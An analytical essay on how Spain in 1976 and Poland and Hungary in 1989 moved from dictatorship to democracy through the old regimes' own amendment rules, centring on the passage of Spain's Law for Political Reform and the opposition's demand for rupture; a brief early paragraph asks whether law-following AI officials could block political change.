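# Negotiated transitions through the old regime's law: Spain 1976, Poland 1989 and Hungary 1989

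## Legal continuity, rupture and negotiated transition

Spain in 1976, and Poland and Hungary in 1989, began their transitions from dictatorship to democracy with a vote in parliament. The old regimes had largely decided who could sit in these parliaments, which voted under the old regimes' amendment rules. Within a year of each vote, the country had elected a new parliament, freely in Spain and Hungary and partly freely in Poland. These votes are puzzling because a dictatorship writes its constitution to stay in power, and most members of its parliament owe it their seats.

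The regimes were quite different. General Francisco Franco ruled Spain from his victory in the civil war of 1936–39 until his death in November 1975. Huntington (1991), in *How Countries Democratize*, classifies his regime as a personal dictatorship, in which power depends on closeness to the leader. Franco's designated successor, King Juan Carlos, made Adolfo Suárez prime minister in July 1976.

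Poland's ruling communists owed their position to the Soviet Union. By the early 1980s their regime combined a decaying one-party system with martial law, both headed by General Wojciech Jaruzelski, and it faced mass opposition from Solidarity, which had begun as a trade union in 1980. Hungary's communists had tried economic reforms under János Kádár, who led the party for thirty-two years until a party conference removed him in May 1988. Their constitution dated from 1949, and their opponents were small circles of intellectuals with far fewer followers than Solidarity.

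These cases also bear on a worry about artificial intelligence. Dictatorships often fall because somebody disobeys. Huntington advises democrats who want to overthrow one that all they really need from the army is unwillingness to defend it. If AI systems come to do the work of officials and police, and their final loyalty is to existing laws and offices, political change that needs disobedience might become impossible. Proposals for law-following AI, which refuses to break a defined set of laws, go some way towards this kind of loyalty. Spain, Poland and Hungary seem to show change that did not need disobedience, because officials could go on obeying the law while it changed. But Poland's transition may have depended partly on disobedience, since strikes in 1988, when Solidarity was still illegal, helped push the government into negotiating.

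### A chain of enactments

Legal continuity means that lawmakers enact every new constitutional rule by the procedure that the previous rules laid down. An invented constitution shows how much can change under that condition. It has four articles:

1. The Party governs.
2. The Party appoints the hundred members of the Assembly.
3. No other party may exist.
4. The Assembly may change any article by a two-thirds vote.

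Seventy members vote to repeal Articles 1 and 3 and to rewrite Article 2 so that citizens elect the Assembly. The newly elected Assembly then uses Article 4 to replace that same article with a rule that requires a referendum as well as two-thirds of the votes. None of the original text remains, and the new order has inherited only a sequence of authorisations. The referendum rule is law because the elected Assembly voted for it, that Assembly was elected under the new Article 2, and the seventy party appointees adopted the new Article 2 under the old Article 4.

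Legal continuity depends on how a rule is made, whatever the rule says. If only sixty members had voted for the changes and the Party's opponents had declared them valid anyway, continuity would have been broken. The same would be true if a congress in a football stadium had proclaimed the new text, even with the whole capital cheering. In either case, the country might have ended up with the same constitution, word for word, and been just as free under it.

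It also has a drawback, because any thirty-four of the appointees can block the change. That makes the appointees a veto holder, a body whose consent the existing rules require for change. If the Party had added an unalterable clause, a fifth article that put Article 1 beyond amendment, even a hundred votes might not have been enough.

Legal continuity can therefore accompany a complete change in the content of the law. Hungary came close to this in 1989. Arato and Miklósi, in *Constitution Making and Transitional Politics in Hungary*, describe what its parliament passed that year as technically an amendment of the Stalinist constitution of 1949, but in fact a new and detailed constitution. Kis (1998), in *Between Reform and Revolution*, thought that no great revolution had changed economy and society more in so short a time than the transitions across the region. The opposite also happens.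 A colonel who arrests the president and takes his place breaks legal continuity, but may leave every other article of the constitution as it was.

### Legality and legitimacy

Legality is conformity with the rules in force, while legitimacy is a justified or widely accepted claim to rule. The communist parliaments of 1989 had legality but very little legitimacy; Verfassungsblog's *Toward a Glorious Revolution* (2019) calls them "formally legal but illegitimate". Neither the old regime nor voters had given the opposition leaders who negotiated the changes any authority to make law. The parliaments could turn an agreement into law and the opposition could make that law more acceptable, but neither side had a popular mandate.

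Critics have held this against the Hungarian settlement ever since. Halmai (2024), in *Rule of Law Backsliding and Memory Politics in Hungary*, calls it a compromise between the elites of the ruling party and the opposition, made without the people. He cites the American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, who argued in 1992 that Hungary should have adopted a wholly new constitution at the start, because the chance to do so fades with time. The Verfassungsblog article replies that "elite" is an odd word for dissidents whom the regime had jailed or watched, and that mass demonstrations in Warsaw and Budapest also mattered. That is a fair description of the people involved, but it does not quite answer the complaint about authorisation, since nobody had elected the negotiators.

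The jurist Hans Kelsen defined revolution as a change of constitution outside the constitution's own rules. By that definition, a country that followed those rules had no revolution, however much else it changed. Arato (2012), in *Conventions, Constituent Assemblies, and Round Tables*, objects that Kelsen treated legality and legitimacy as one thing and so allowed for only two main types of change, reform and revolution. Treating them separately gives four types.

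| | Legitimacy continues | Legitimacy breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Legality continues** | Reform | Coordinated transition |
| **Legality breaks** | Coup by an organ of government; constitutional convention | Revolution |

Kis's term "coordinated transition" fits Poland and Hungary well. Parliament went on passing laws as before, but the government now based its claim to obedience on the voters' choice rather than the party's historic mission. Arato puts two very different cases in the lower left-hand cell: Louis Napoleon's coup, in which a French president overthrew the constitution he served under, and the American type of convention, which can step outside the amendment rules while the existing institutions keep their standing. He adds that the resemblance is merely formal.

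Spain is harder to place in the table, partly because its reformers did not want the break in legitimacy to show. Huntington calls their method "backward legitimacy", meaning that the new order is acceptable because the old one produced it, and the old order looks better in retrospect for having done so. Suárez followed the procedures of Franco's constitution while abolishing it, which gave people loyal to the old institutions a reason to accept the result. Huntington goes too far when he concludes that no Francoist could complain of procedural irregularities, because Franco's laws declared some of their own principles unalterable and so gave hardliners something to complain about.

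### Round tables and constituent assemblies

Amendment power is the authority to change a constitution under its own rules. In the invented country, the Assembly has this power and Article 4 sets its limits. Constituent power is the authority to make a constitution free of the old one, and is usually attributed to "the people". Rubinelli and Selinger (2021) note that the idea has had this meaning at least since the French Revolution. Verfassungsblog's *Restoring Self-Governance* describes it as the power of a nation's people, acting as a body, to alter the constitution without complying with the amendment procedure. The congress in the football stadium claims this power, but those gathered there are not the whole people, and a rival congress across town can make the same claim.

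A constituent assembly is the classical way to give the claim substance. Voters elect it to write a constitution, and in the European revolutionary tradition it holds all power while it sits, usually beside a provisional government that has replaced the old one. A round table is an unelected body in which rulers and opposition negotiate. It has no power to make law, so it depends on the old parliament to enact whatever it agrees. An assembly can settle a question by majority vote, but a round table needs the agreement of both sides because either can leave.

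In Hungary early in 1989, an elected constituent assembly may well have been more dangerous than negotiation, although it sounds more democratic. Groups in the moderate opposition proposed one, as did reformers close to the ruling party somewhat later, but the radical opposition refused. According to Arato and Miklósi, the communists were the only group organised well enough to win an early election, and a communist majority could then have written a constitution that protected the party, with more formal legitimacy than the sitting parliament had. Negotiating first and holding elections afterwards gave the opposition time to organise. The drawback was that ordinary parliaments, rather than an assembly elected for the task, did all the constitution-making. Bulgaria and South Africa later avoided this by using a round table to agree the interim rules and then an elected assembly to write the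 final constitution.

There is some dispute over whether a round table itself makes a constitution. The Verfassungsblog article holds that participants in the round tables of 1989 saw their task as preparing free elections and meant to leave the constitution to an elected assembly. This correctly describes what the opposition intended, and it fits the Polish agreements of April 1989, which contained transitional arrangements but no new constitution. It does not fit the outcome in Hungary, where the negotiators started with the same limited aim but eventually agreed on almost an entire constitution.

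Spain had no round table in 1976. Arato therefore treats it as a marginal case, which began as a reform from above but did not remain one. In his account, the reform law served as an interim constitution, Suárez opened negotiations later than is usual in such transitions, and the parliament elected in 1977 drafted the permanent one.

Arato argues more broadly that in this way of making a constitution no body, at any stage, may speak for the whole sovereign people, so constituent power is exercised in stages and under law. Baquerizo Minuche (2020), in *On 'legal continuity' in the post-sovereign model of constitution-making*, disputes the notion of legal continuity on which this claim rests. Arato concedes that the round table is strictly relevant only to exits from dictatorship where the opposition is too weak to make a revolution.

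### Pacts and types of transition

In a pacted transition, rulers and opposition negotiate the terms of a change of regime. The idea owes most to Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, whose *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* appeared in 1986. In a pact, as they understood it, a small set of actors agree, not always publicly, to redefine the rules for exercising power and to guarantee one another's vital interests. They also held that transitions begin with a split inside the regime between hardliners, who want to keep it as it is, and softliners, who think it needs some kind of electoral approval to last. Spain was among their examples of a pact, but the book appeared three years before the transitions in Poland and Hungary.

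In *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, Linz and Stepan make Spain the paradigm of *reforma pactada–ruptura pactada*, a label that joins two rival Spanish slogans. *Reforma* meant change by the regime's own institutions under its own laws. *Ruptura* was the opposition's demand for a provisional government and a constituent process independent of Franco's laws. In a *ruptura pactada*, the two sides negotiate a substantive break with the old regime and carry it out in legal form. For other countries, Linz and Stepan begin from the type of regime because they think it determines which pacts are available. They classify Poland under authoritarian communism and Hungary under post-totalitarianism, their term for a system that is past its totalitarian phase. They are wary of making too much of pacts. They note that only three of the eight paths to democracy Stepan had described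 earlier involved one, and that a pact can be very democratic or very undemocratic in its aims and effects.

Huntington classifies transitions by who took the lead. In a transformation, the rulers lead. In a replacement, the opposition leads and the regime collapses or is overthrown. In a "transplacement", the two act jointly. Of the thirty-five cases he counted between 1974 and 1990, sixteen were transformations, eleven transplacements, six replacements and two foreign interventions. He classes Spain and Hungary as transformations and Poland as a transplacement. When the Polish dissident Adam Michnik said that his country was following "the Spanish way to democracy", Huntington disagreed because, in his view, Jaruzelski was a reluctant democrat whom circumstances had to push. He thought the Hungarian reformer Imre Pozsgay did considerably resemble Juan Carlos or Suárez.

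*Modes of Transition and Democratization* (Munck and Leff 1997) leaves out Spain and nearly reverses Huntington's classification of Poland and Hungary. Munck and Leff sort transitions by who pressed for change and how confrontational the process was, and they label Poland "reform through transaction" and Hungary "reform through extrication". Huntington points out that earlier work by Donald Share and Scott Mainwaring used "transaction" for what he calls transformation and "extrication" for what he calls transplacement. The definitions have shifted a little since then, but the disagreement is real. It arises because Huntington focuses on the reformers inside the Hungarian party, who started early and wanted to go far, while Munck and Leff focus on how much the Polish communists kept, including a 35 per cent limit on the lower-house seats the opposition could contest.

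The evidence favours seeing Hungary's transition as joint action rather than, as Huntington does, leadership from above. The party began with its own drafts, but by Arato and Miklósi's account it gave them up in June 1989 as a basis for the talks, and neither side was strong enough to dictate terms through that summer.

None of these schemes classifies countries by whether they preserved legal continuity, and transitions that did so fall into several of their categories. Chile is the clearest example outside Europe. The push for change there came from outside the regime and against the wishes of its ruler, General Augusto Pinochet, but his opponents had to work within the legal framework he had made, starting with a plebiscite that his constitution required. Munck and Leff call this "reform from below".

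## Spain 1975–1976: how Franco's parliament passed the Law for Political Reform

### Franco's constitution and its amendment rule

When Franco died on 20 November 1975, Spain had seven Fundamental Laws instead of a single written constitution. The first was a labour charter, issued in 1938 during the civil war. Later laws set up a parliament (1942), listed the rights of Spaniards (1945), provided for referendums (1945), settled the succession (1947), laid down the principles of the National Movement, the regime's single party (1958), and organised the state as a whole (1967). Blakeley (2016), in *«Vestir el muñeco»*, describes these laws as a façade of legal normality while Franco lived. After his death, his institutions relied on them to defend their legitimacy.

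Of the roughly 530 members of Franco's parliament, the Cortes, 150 represented the official trade union, 111 local government and 100 the National Council of the Movement, a body that guarded the regime's ideology (Sánchez Navarro, 1990, *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes*). Franco had picked forty of the councillors himself. Heads of household and married women chose 104 "family representatives", which was the nearest thing to popular election. Many members held their seats because of another post, and lost them if the government removed them from that post. The regime called this "organic" democracy, meaning representation through family, municipality and union instead of through parties.

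Under Article 10 of the Succession Law of 1947, modifying or repealing any of the Fundamental Laws required a decision of the Cortes followed by a national referendum. The National Council had to give an opinion beforehand, but the government could ignore it. Article 10 specified no majority in the Cortes, but in 1976 the threshold was two-thirds of the members present.

This rule was demanding but could be met. The difficulty came from the 1958 law, under which the Movement's principles were "permanent and unalterable" by their very nature and any law that infringed them was void, whatever its rank. Members of the Cortes swore to uphold the principles, as Juan Carlos had when Franco named him successor. The eighth principle made political organisations outside the organic system illegal, so a parliament of freely competing parties seemed to require amending a principle that nobody had the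 power to amend.

### "From law to law"

Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, a professor of constitutional law who had been deputy head of government under Franco, did the most to get round this. Juan Carlos offered to make him prime minister, but he replied that he would be more useful as president of the Cortes. He got that post together with the presidency of the Council of the Realm, which drew up the list of candidates for prime minister. Popular accounts sum up his plan as "from law to law".

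Blakeley reports that he assured the king that the oath did not tie his hands, because the principles could be amended like everything else. The members who steered the reform through the Cortes in November 1976 argued along the same lines. Their case, together with his, comes to this:

1. Under Article 10, the Cortes and the voters together can modify or repeal any Fundamental Law.
2. The Law of Principles is a Fundamental Law.
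3. It has no higher rank than the others, and the clause that calls the principles permanent has no higher rank than the rest of the law it belongs to.
4. The Cortes and the voters can therefore change the principles, and the clause about their permanence as well.
5. An oath to the Fundamental Laws covers all of them, including Article 10, so a member who uses Article 10 does not break the oath.

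The argument depends on the claim that the Law of Principles ranked no higher than the other Fundamental Laws. Fernando Suárez, who spoke for the bill and was no relation of the prime minister, said bluntly that the Law of Principles was just another Fundamental Law, whatever its text said. Reformers could also point out that the 1967 law had altered several earlier Fundamental Laws in Franco's lifetime, though this precedent did not prove that the principles themselves could be changed.

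The wording of the 1958 law supported Blas Piñar, the bill's chief opponent in the Cortes. It made a law of any rank void if it infringed the principles, so a new Fundamental Law that infringed them would be void too. Piñar added that the principles came before the Fundamental Laws and were their foundation, because they expressed the ideals for which Franco's side had fought the civil war. In a debate in June, Raimundo Fernández-Cuesta, an old leader of the fascist Falange, had already argued more generally that a constitution is a set of values, and that amendment may change its forms but never the values. There was also a moral argument that only people who had not sworn to the principles could alter them.

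One weakness of Piñar's reading is that it treats the 1958 law as a limit on Article 10, and so as a modification of an earlier Fundamental Law. Article 10 required a referendum for that, but Franco held none on the 1958 law. His only two referendums were in 1947, on the Succession Law, and in 1966, on the law that organised the state. Piñar could have answered, correctly, that Franco stood above such procedures, but that would have been awkward to argue while accusing others of breaking the rules.

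A broader objection was that the government was evading the constitution it claimed to follow, even if every step was correct. Piñar called the reform an attempt to make a rupture look legal. José María Fernández de la Vega, another hardliner, listed what would disappear: representation by family, municipality and union, the National Council, and the Movement itself. People with quite different politics saw the same problem. The socialist professor Enrique Tierno Galván wrote in 1976 that the government was bound both to respect totalitarian legislation and to destroy it, a task he ridiculed as impossible. The jurist Pablo Lucas Verdú spoke of legality breaking itself. Sánchez Navarro notes that the hardliners and the left-wing opposition outside parliament had come to almost the same view, that this Cortes could not itself make any real change.

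The bill's defenders gave two replies that were hard to reconcile. Noel Zapico, a trade-union member, conceded that the bill was contrary to the constitution, but said that every proposal to change a constitution is contrary to it until it passes. Landelino Lavilla, the justice minister, said that the bill did not set out to repeal the constitutional order and was only a new part of it. Zapico's reply is more honest and stronger, because he did not have to pretend about what the bill would do. Fernández-Miranda made much the same argument at a press conference on 12 November. He said that the reform would create a radically different political situation from within existing law, and that it was obstinate to call this a rupture merely because the change was substantial.

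He wrote more candidly in his diary that the question would lose its importance once Spain had a democratically legitimate Cortes, and that raising it openly before then meant poking at deep wounds. The members never voted on the legal question separately.

*La Ley para la Reforma Política* (Contreras Casado and Cebrián Zazurca, 2015) quotes a more damaging charge that another jurist, Francisco Rubio Llorente, made in 1979. He held that change "within the law" had involved a long series of flagrant violations of the law from early 1976 on, and that observance of the law was an accepted fiction. The others complained that the reformers had followed the rules in order to destroy them, whereas he claimed that they had not always followed them.

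### Why the first reform failed

Juan Carlos began his reign with Franco's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, still in office. In January 1976 Arias promised the Cortes a democracy that would be "Spanish" and not copied from anyone, and praised Franco at length in the same speech. The interior minister, Manuel Fraga, was the one with a plan. He wanted a lower house elected solely by universal suffrage and a corporate chamber with equal powers, where the representatives of unions, municipalities and professions would keep their seats. Gutiérrez Carreras (2017), in *Antecedentes de la Ley para la Reforma Política*, points out that this odd arrangement had a practical purpose, because the sitting members would have to vote for it.

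Arias sent the plan to a joint commission of ministers and National Councillors, which met nine times between February and April and mostly delayed it. Adolfo Suárez, then the minister for the Movement, sent Fraga a report that defended the regime's essentials and obstructed his proposals. Fraga later believed Suárez had done this because he wanted to lead the reform himself.

The commission's proposals went to the Cortes as separate bills. A law on public meetings passed in May with hardly any opposition. On 9 June the members voted by 338 to 91, with 25 abstentions, for a law permitting political associations, which were parties in all but name. Suárez made the main speech in its favour. Belonging to a party was still a crime, however, and a bill to amend the Penal Code came up the same afternoon. Hardliners feared that it would open the way to the Communist Party. During the debate, news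 arrived of the murder of a local Movement official in the Basque Country. Arias withdrew the bill, so the Penal Code still prohibited the parties that the new law allowed.

A few days later the National Council rejected the drafts for changing the Fundamental Laws. The king asked Arias to resign, and he did on 1 July. Fernández-Miranda, as president of the Council of the Realm, then managed to get Suárez on to its list of three candidates, and the king chose him. Almost everyone who wanted democracy was dismayed, because Suárez had spent his whole career in the Movement.

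### Drafting the bill

The new government revived the Penal Code bill and won the vote in July by 245 to 175, with 57 abstentions. This was far short of the two-thirds majority that a Fundamental Law required.

Suárez gave up Fraga's approach of revising the Fundamental Laws article by article. Instead, he took to the Cortes a short bill that provided for a new, elected parliament and left the rest of the constitution for that parliament to decide. Fernández-Miranda wrote a draft over the weekend of 21–22 August and handed it to Suárez on the 23rd. Fernández-Miranda's family and admirers have said that the law was his work alone, as did Rodolfo Martín Villa, a minister in the Suárez government.

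Alfonso Osorio, Suárez's deputy, called this "an enormous exaggeration", and Gutiérrez Carreras supports him with documents. Several people in and around the two governments had written reform plans by that summer, including Fraga, Osorio, Antonio Garrigues, Eduardo Navarro and Miguel Herrero de Miñón. Fraga had argued on 28 February for changing as few articles as possible, so as not to prejudge the future constitution. José Manuel Otero Novas wrote a plan at Suárez's request that covered both strategy and law. He had at hand a newspaper article by the Christian Democrat José María Gil Robles that had already identified the essential step. The idea of going from law to law was common among lawyers and politicians then.

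This evidence shows that the main ideas were in circulation, but not that Fernández-Miranda copied them from anybody. Gutiérrez Carreras admits that he does not know whether Suárez passed on the Otero Novas paper, and he does not dispute that Fernández-Miranda's text was brilliant and remarkably concise. Fernández-Miranda's draft was titled a law *of* political reform. Lavilla changed "of" to *for* during the cabinet's discussion because the bill was only supposed to make reform possible.

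The final text had five articles:

- Article 1 based democracy on the supremacy of law as the expression of the people's sovereign will, and made fundamental rights binding on every organ of the state. The Cortes would make the laws and the king would sanction them.
- Article 2 created a Congress and a Senate elected by universal, direct and secret suffrage. The king could appoint extra senators, up to a fifth of the number elected.
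- Article 3 was a new amendment rule. The government or the Congress could propose a constitutional reform, an absolute majority of each chamber had to approve it, and a referendum had to follow. If the chambers could not agree, a joint session would decide by absolute majority.
- Article 4 dealt with ordinary legislation.
- Article 5 let the king put any political question of national interest to a referendum.

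Transitional provisions set the new chambers at 350 deputies and 207 elected senators and let the government regulate the first election. A final provision made the law the eighth Fundamental Law.

Article 3 mattered most for legal continuity. It moved the amendment power from a chamber of appointees and corporate delegates to one that voters would elect, so the reformers needed to use the old amendment rule only once, to replace it.

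The bill preserved the Council of the Realm and the powers that the 1967 law gave to the head of state, which the king now held. It had no repeal clause. According to Contreras Casado and Cebrián Zazurca, this was deliberate, because a list of what the bill abolished would have forced the government to admit in writing that the regime was over. A few members proposed amendments asking for such a list, but none was adopted.

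### Generals, councillors and a faster procedure

On 8 September, two days before the cabinet approved the bill, Suárez explained it to the military high command. He implied, or perhaps said outright, that he would not legalise the Communist Party. The generals acquiesced, which reassured the politicians who had to vote next.

The National Council debated the bill until 8 October. Gonzalo Fernández de la Mora, the bill's harshest critic on the council, wanted to improve the regime's institutions and keep them. Suárez read out a short speech, and the councillors, who had applauded the other speakers, sat in silence. They approved their report by 80 votes to 13, with 6 abstentions. The councillors accepted in it that there would be a reform, presented it as a continuation of Franco's work, and asked for major changes: representation of corporate interests in the Senate, a majority system of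 election, and an electoral law made by the existing Cortes. They also objected to the bill's openly democratic preamble.

The government's only concession was to remove the preamble. It sent the articles to the Cortes unchanged on 15 October. The day after the final vote, Diario 16's *La ley del referéndum* (1976) still said that the preamble would appear in the official gazette with the law, but the law has none. Sánchez Navarro repeats a suggestion that some councillors accepted the bill because the king would be able to appoint about forty senators, the same as the number of councillors Franco had appointed.

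The first danger in the Cortes was the committee on Fundamental Laws. According to Blakeley, more than half of its members were hardliners, who could have blocked the bill by never finishing with it. Fernández-Miranda had dealt with this in April by introducing an urgent procedure. A bill he declared urgent skipped the committee debate and went to the full chamber, which could vote on it twenty-five days after its publication. He had already tried out the procedure under Arias, on the laws about meetings and associations, so by the autumn it did not look like a device invented for Suárez.

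The president of the Cortes modified the urgent procedure again for this bill. The official bulletin of 21 October published the change together with the bill and the National Council's report (Cortes Españolas, 1976). The new rule set no fixed time limit on the debate but let the president close it whenever he saw fit. Rubio Llorente's complaint applies to changes like this one. The rules were changing while the chamber used them, and the man who changed them was also managing the bill. However, the Cortes held every required vote, and a president does not obviously break the constitution by setting his chamber's timetable. The complaint therefore casts more doubt on whether the members deliberated freely than on whether the law was valid.

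A panel of five members examined and defended the bill. All were born between 1932 and 1936, too young to fight in the civil war. Fernández-Miranda had chosen them to appeal to different groups in the chamber. They included a trade unionist, a representative of local government and, most usefully, Miguel Primo de Rivera, a friend of the king and nephew of the Falange's founder. The panel made two substantive changes. It required a referendum for every future constitutional reform, and it allowed corrections to the proportional system for electing the Congress, to avoid too many small parties.

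### Three days in November

The Cortes Españolas' *Diario de las Sesiones del Pleno* (1976) records that the session began at 5:05 p.m. on Tuesday 16 November. Members had submitted 83 amendments, of which 19 had the ten supporters they needed to reach the floor. Three amendments would have returned the whole bill. One of them came from a member who thought the bill was not democratic enough, but he did not pursue it.

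Fernández-Miranda announced at the start that the Cortes could vote in three ways: once on the whole bill, with a two-thirds majority; on sections separately by simple majority and then on the whole by two-thirds; or on certain points, returning any that failed to committee. He would not reveal his choice until the debate was over. When a member protested that nobody knew what they would be voting on, he answered that they knew the possible methods, if not which one he would choose, and that he was entitled to decide when the time came.

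He was worried about separate votes because each amendment would have needed its own majority. Each time, opponents of the whole bill could have joined with members who disliked a detail, and enough small changes could have altered the bill beyond recognition. A single vote made members choose between this reform and none.

The main threat came from Alianza Popular, the new right-wing alliance formed around Fraga. On the second day its spokesman, Cruz Martínez Esteruelas, said that its members would abstain unless the Cortes voted on the amendments first. The alliance wanted the Congress to be elected by a majority system, under which it expected to win seats. Blakeley gives the group 180 members, whereas Sánchez Navarro counts about 100 allied to it. Either number could have blocked the bill, which needed the votes of two-thirds of those present. An abstention therefore did as much harm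 as a vote against, as the journalist Lorenzo Contreras explained the next day in *Victoria de la democracia*. In the end 425 members voted in favour. With 100 fewer votes, the bill would have fallen just short.

The government kept proportional representation but limited its effects. Each province would be a constituency with a guaranteed minimum of deputies, which gave extra weight to the rural provinces, where the right expected to do well. Parties would also need a minimum share of the vote. Eduardo Navarro, who worked on one of the reform drafts, later claimed that the government had wanted these limits all along and had held them back for bargaining on Fernández-Miranda's advice. If that is true, the government conceded to Alianza Popular something it already wanted.

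The members approved the electoral amendment by itself and then voted on the bill as a whole. The clerks called their names one by one on television, and each had to stand up and answer yes, no or abstain. Contreras Casado and Cebrián Zazurca reproduce the result from the official record:

| | Members |
|---|---|
| Total membership | 531 |
| Present | 497 |
| In favour | 425 |
| Against | 59 |
| Abstaining | 13 |

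The record gives the two-thirds threshold as 330 votes, although two-thirds of 497 is slightly more than 331. The discrepancy did not affect the result, and neither did the 34 absences, some of which were probably convenient for the bill's supporters. The historian Paul Preston reports that Fernández-Miranda had sent a number of hardliners on an official visit to Panama, with a stop in the Caribbean. If every absent member had come back and voted no, the bill would still have had 80 per cent of the vote. The session closed at 9.35 in the evening with the members applauding themselves at length.

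### Why they voted to abolish their own chamber

A habit of obedience cannot explain why the members of parliament accepted a radical reform after resisting a timid one. They owed their positions to the state, and parliament had rarely opposed a government on anything important. But five months before they passed the law, they had given Arias so much trouble that he withdrew a bill, and in July 175 of them had voted against Suárez.

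The government lobbied members of parliament hard. Ministers met them individually and warned that opponents would have no place in the new politics. They encouraged members who thought they were popular in their provinces to stand for election. Suárez insisted that nobody had bought votes. Martín Villa recalled that ministers did everything short of going to bed with the members. There were also rumours of blackmail with compromising files, which Contreras Casado and Cebrián Zazurca consider hard to verify and unlikely to have affected enough people to explain the result.

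Members were thinking about their future seats. During the argument over the electoral system, Dionisio Martín Sanz, a trade-union representative in the Cortes who opposed the bill, remarked that everybody was really wondering which method would bring them back. Sánchez Navarro found that family and local representatives, who had some following of their own, were less likely than average to oppose the bill, and that members who depended on the Movement or the unions were more likely to. About eighty members of the old Cortes sat in the one elected in 1977. Of those who had voted against the bill, only Piñar ever won a seat in the Congress.

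But eighty is a small number compared with the 425 who had voted yes. Alianza Popular, which had bargained hard over the electoral system, won only sixteen seats in the Congress in 1977. Ambition can explain the vote only if many members were too optimistic about their chances, which is quite possible, as none of them had ever fought a free election.

King Juan Carlos's support also mattered. Franco had chosen him personally, so opposing him implied that Franco had chosen badly. The army's influence is harder to judge. The high command had not blocked the bill, but the officers who sat in the Cortes were the group least willing to support it. Of the 28 military members, 13 voted against, 14 voted in favour and one was absent. Four of those who voted in favour were ministers.

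Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca gives the most careful explanation of the difference between June and November, based on a comparison of the members' votes on the Arias bills and on the Law for Political Reform. He argues that most of the undecided members mainly wanted to avoid being in the minority. Under Arias they could not tell which side would win, because the reform came in several bills and nobody knew how much depended on each. In November there was one bill, everybody knew the king and the government supported it, and Alianza Popular's leaders could deliver a large bloc of votes. Once members expected the others to vote yes, they had a reason to do so themselves. He estimates that this explains about 190 of the yes votes, which is plausible because the bill received 180 more votes than the Penal Code amendments had in July.

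Blakeley accepts this and asks who arranged the choice so that it would work. She borrows the term "heresthetics" from the American political scientist William Riker, who used it for winning by setting up a decision so that others have reason to join you, whether or not you persuade them. Examples include Fernández-Miranda's faster procedure, his secrecy about the method of voting and his insistence on a single vote. The roll call was another, because it made members who had spent their careers pleasing the government answer in front of the whole country.

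She also stresses appearances. Her title comes from "dressing the dummy", an expression for policies that only had to look right, which Fernández-Miranda had often heard as a minister. She coded the three days of speeches by theme and found that loyalty came up constantly. Speakers declared their loyalty to Franco, to the principles or to the king, sometimes to all of them at once, and seemed to care more about being seen to be loyal than about whom or what they were loyal to. The bill's form let them profess loyalty even as they prepared to vote to abolish Franco's institutions, because they could describe the bill as the completion of his work. Admiral Gabriel Pita da Veiga, the navy minister and a close friend of Franco's, said after the vote that his conscience was clear because the democratic reforms would be made through Francoist legality.

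Televised speeches are weak evidence of private motives, since a member who voted yes in the hope of a seat had good reason to talk about loyalty. The two explanations are compatible. Members needed a reason to switch sides and an honourable way to explain the switch, which legal continuity gave them. Legal continuity probably mattered most to men like the admiral, who had little to gain from elections.

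### The referendum of 15 December

Article 10 still required voters to approve the bill. The question on the ballot was "Do you approve of the Political Reform Bill?" Piñar's party, Fuerza Nueva, and the Falange campaigned for a no vote. Most of the democratic opposition, which had no part in drafting the bill, called for abstention.

The referendum campaign was unfair. The government had the use of state money and television, and opposition leaders complained that it was using the king as well. Suárez spoke to the nation on the eve of the vote. The referendum decree described voting as a duty as well as a right, so anyone who urged abstention was in an uncertain legal position, and how much the authorities tolerated depended on the political mood.

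Turnout in the referendum was 77.7 per cent; 94.1 per cent of voters said yes and about 2.5 per cent said no. About 73 per cent of the whole electorate therefore voted in favour, so the bill would have passed even if every abstainer had voted against it. The campaign was so one-sided that the result does not show how people would have voted after a free debate, but it did show the hardliners how little support they had in the country. Contreras Casado and Cebrián Zazurca call the vote a democratic exercise within a still authoritarian framework. They argue that it was the first real national referendum in Spanish history, because Franco had used his two referendums to endorse himself.

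The Law for Political Reform became Law 1 of 1977, dated 4 January. The voters elected the new Cortes on 15 June.

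## Reform or rupture: the Spanish dispute from 1974 to the 1978 Constitution

Most of Franco's long-standing opponents thought the Law for Political Reform was the wrong way to end his regime. Part of their objection was legal. Teaching material from UNED, Spain's national distance university, describes two views of the constitutional position after Franco's victory. On the first, the Fundamental Laws were a complete constitutional system, and nobody could ignore the forty years of his rule. On the second, the civil war had broken Spain's constitutional history, and the last real constitution was the Republic's, from 1931. Those who held the second view demanded *ruptura* because they thought a dictator's amendment rule had no authority, even if it was followed carefully.

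### What the opposition demanded

In July 1974, while Franco was ill, a new alliance, the Junta Democrática de España, issued a declaration in Madrid and Paris. The Communist Party (PCE) was its main force, and its other members included Tierno Galván's small socialist party and a group of independents around the lawyer Antonio García-Trevijano. The Junta made twelve demands, starting with the replacement of the government by a provisional one. It also wanted a complete amnesty for political acts, legal status for every party without exception, free trade unions, the right to strike, a free press, and recognition of the Catalan, Basque and Galician peoples within a united Spanish state. Between twelve and eighteen months after civil liberties were restored, the people would vote on whether Spain should be a monarchy or a republic.

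The Junta was less hostile to the state than the word *ruptura* suggests. Its leaders argued that the state could continue only if the regime ended. They wanted politically neutral armed forces that dealt only with external defence, and appealed to the officers' patriotism and professional honour. None of the Junta's twelve points called for dismissing officers, judges or policemen. The leaders misjudged Juan Carlos, thinking the regime was counting on him to keep his oath to it.

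A rival alliance, the Plataforma de Convergencia Democrática, appeared in June 1975. The Socialist Party (PSOE) led it, and its members included Christian democrats, social democrats, regional nationalists and some Maoists. Muñoz Barrutia, in *Una derrota dulce*, explains that both alliances wanted *ruptura* but disagreed about how to get it. The Junta was working towards a national strike that would bring down the regime, with itself as the basis of the provisional government. Most of the Plataforma expected to wear the regime down gradually, and wanted the parties to be free to act independently as soon as it fell. The PSOE in particular did not want to be the communists' junior partner.

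The Junta had its chance within weeks of Franco's death. Two-thirds of Spain's collective wage agreements were due for renewal that winter, and in January 1976 more than 300,000 workers went on strike in Madrid. An account published online by the PCE (2026) describes tens of thousands marching there on 20 January despite a huge police presence. The strikers opposed a wage freeze, but also called for amnesty, democracy and free unions. But the strikes did not spread across the country, and by mid-January the organisers had to retreat. In seventeen months the Junta had neither produced a national strike nor won over the banks, the Church or the army. The PCE decided it needed the Plataforma and threatened to leave the Junta if its partners would not negotiate.

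On 26 March 1976 the two alliances merged as Coordinación Democrática. The members still wanted a broad coalition to take power and open a constituent process, but the Christian democrats of Izquierda Democrática would join only if every mass action required a unanimous decision. The PSOE supported them and the others gave in, so even the most cautious party in the alliance could veto mass action, the alliance's main means of pressure.

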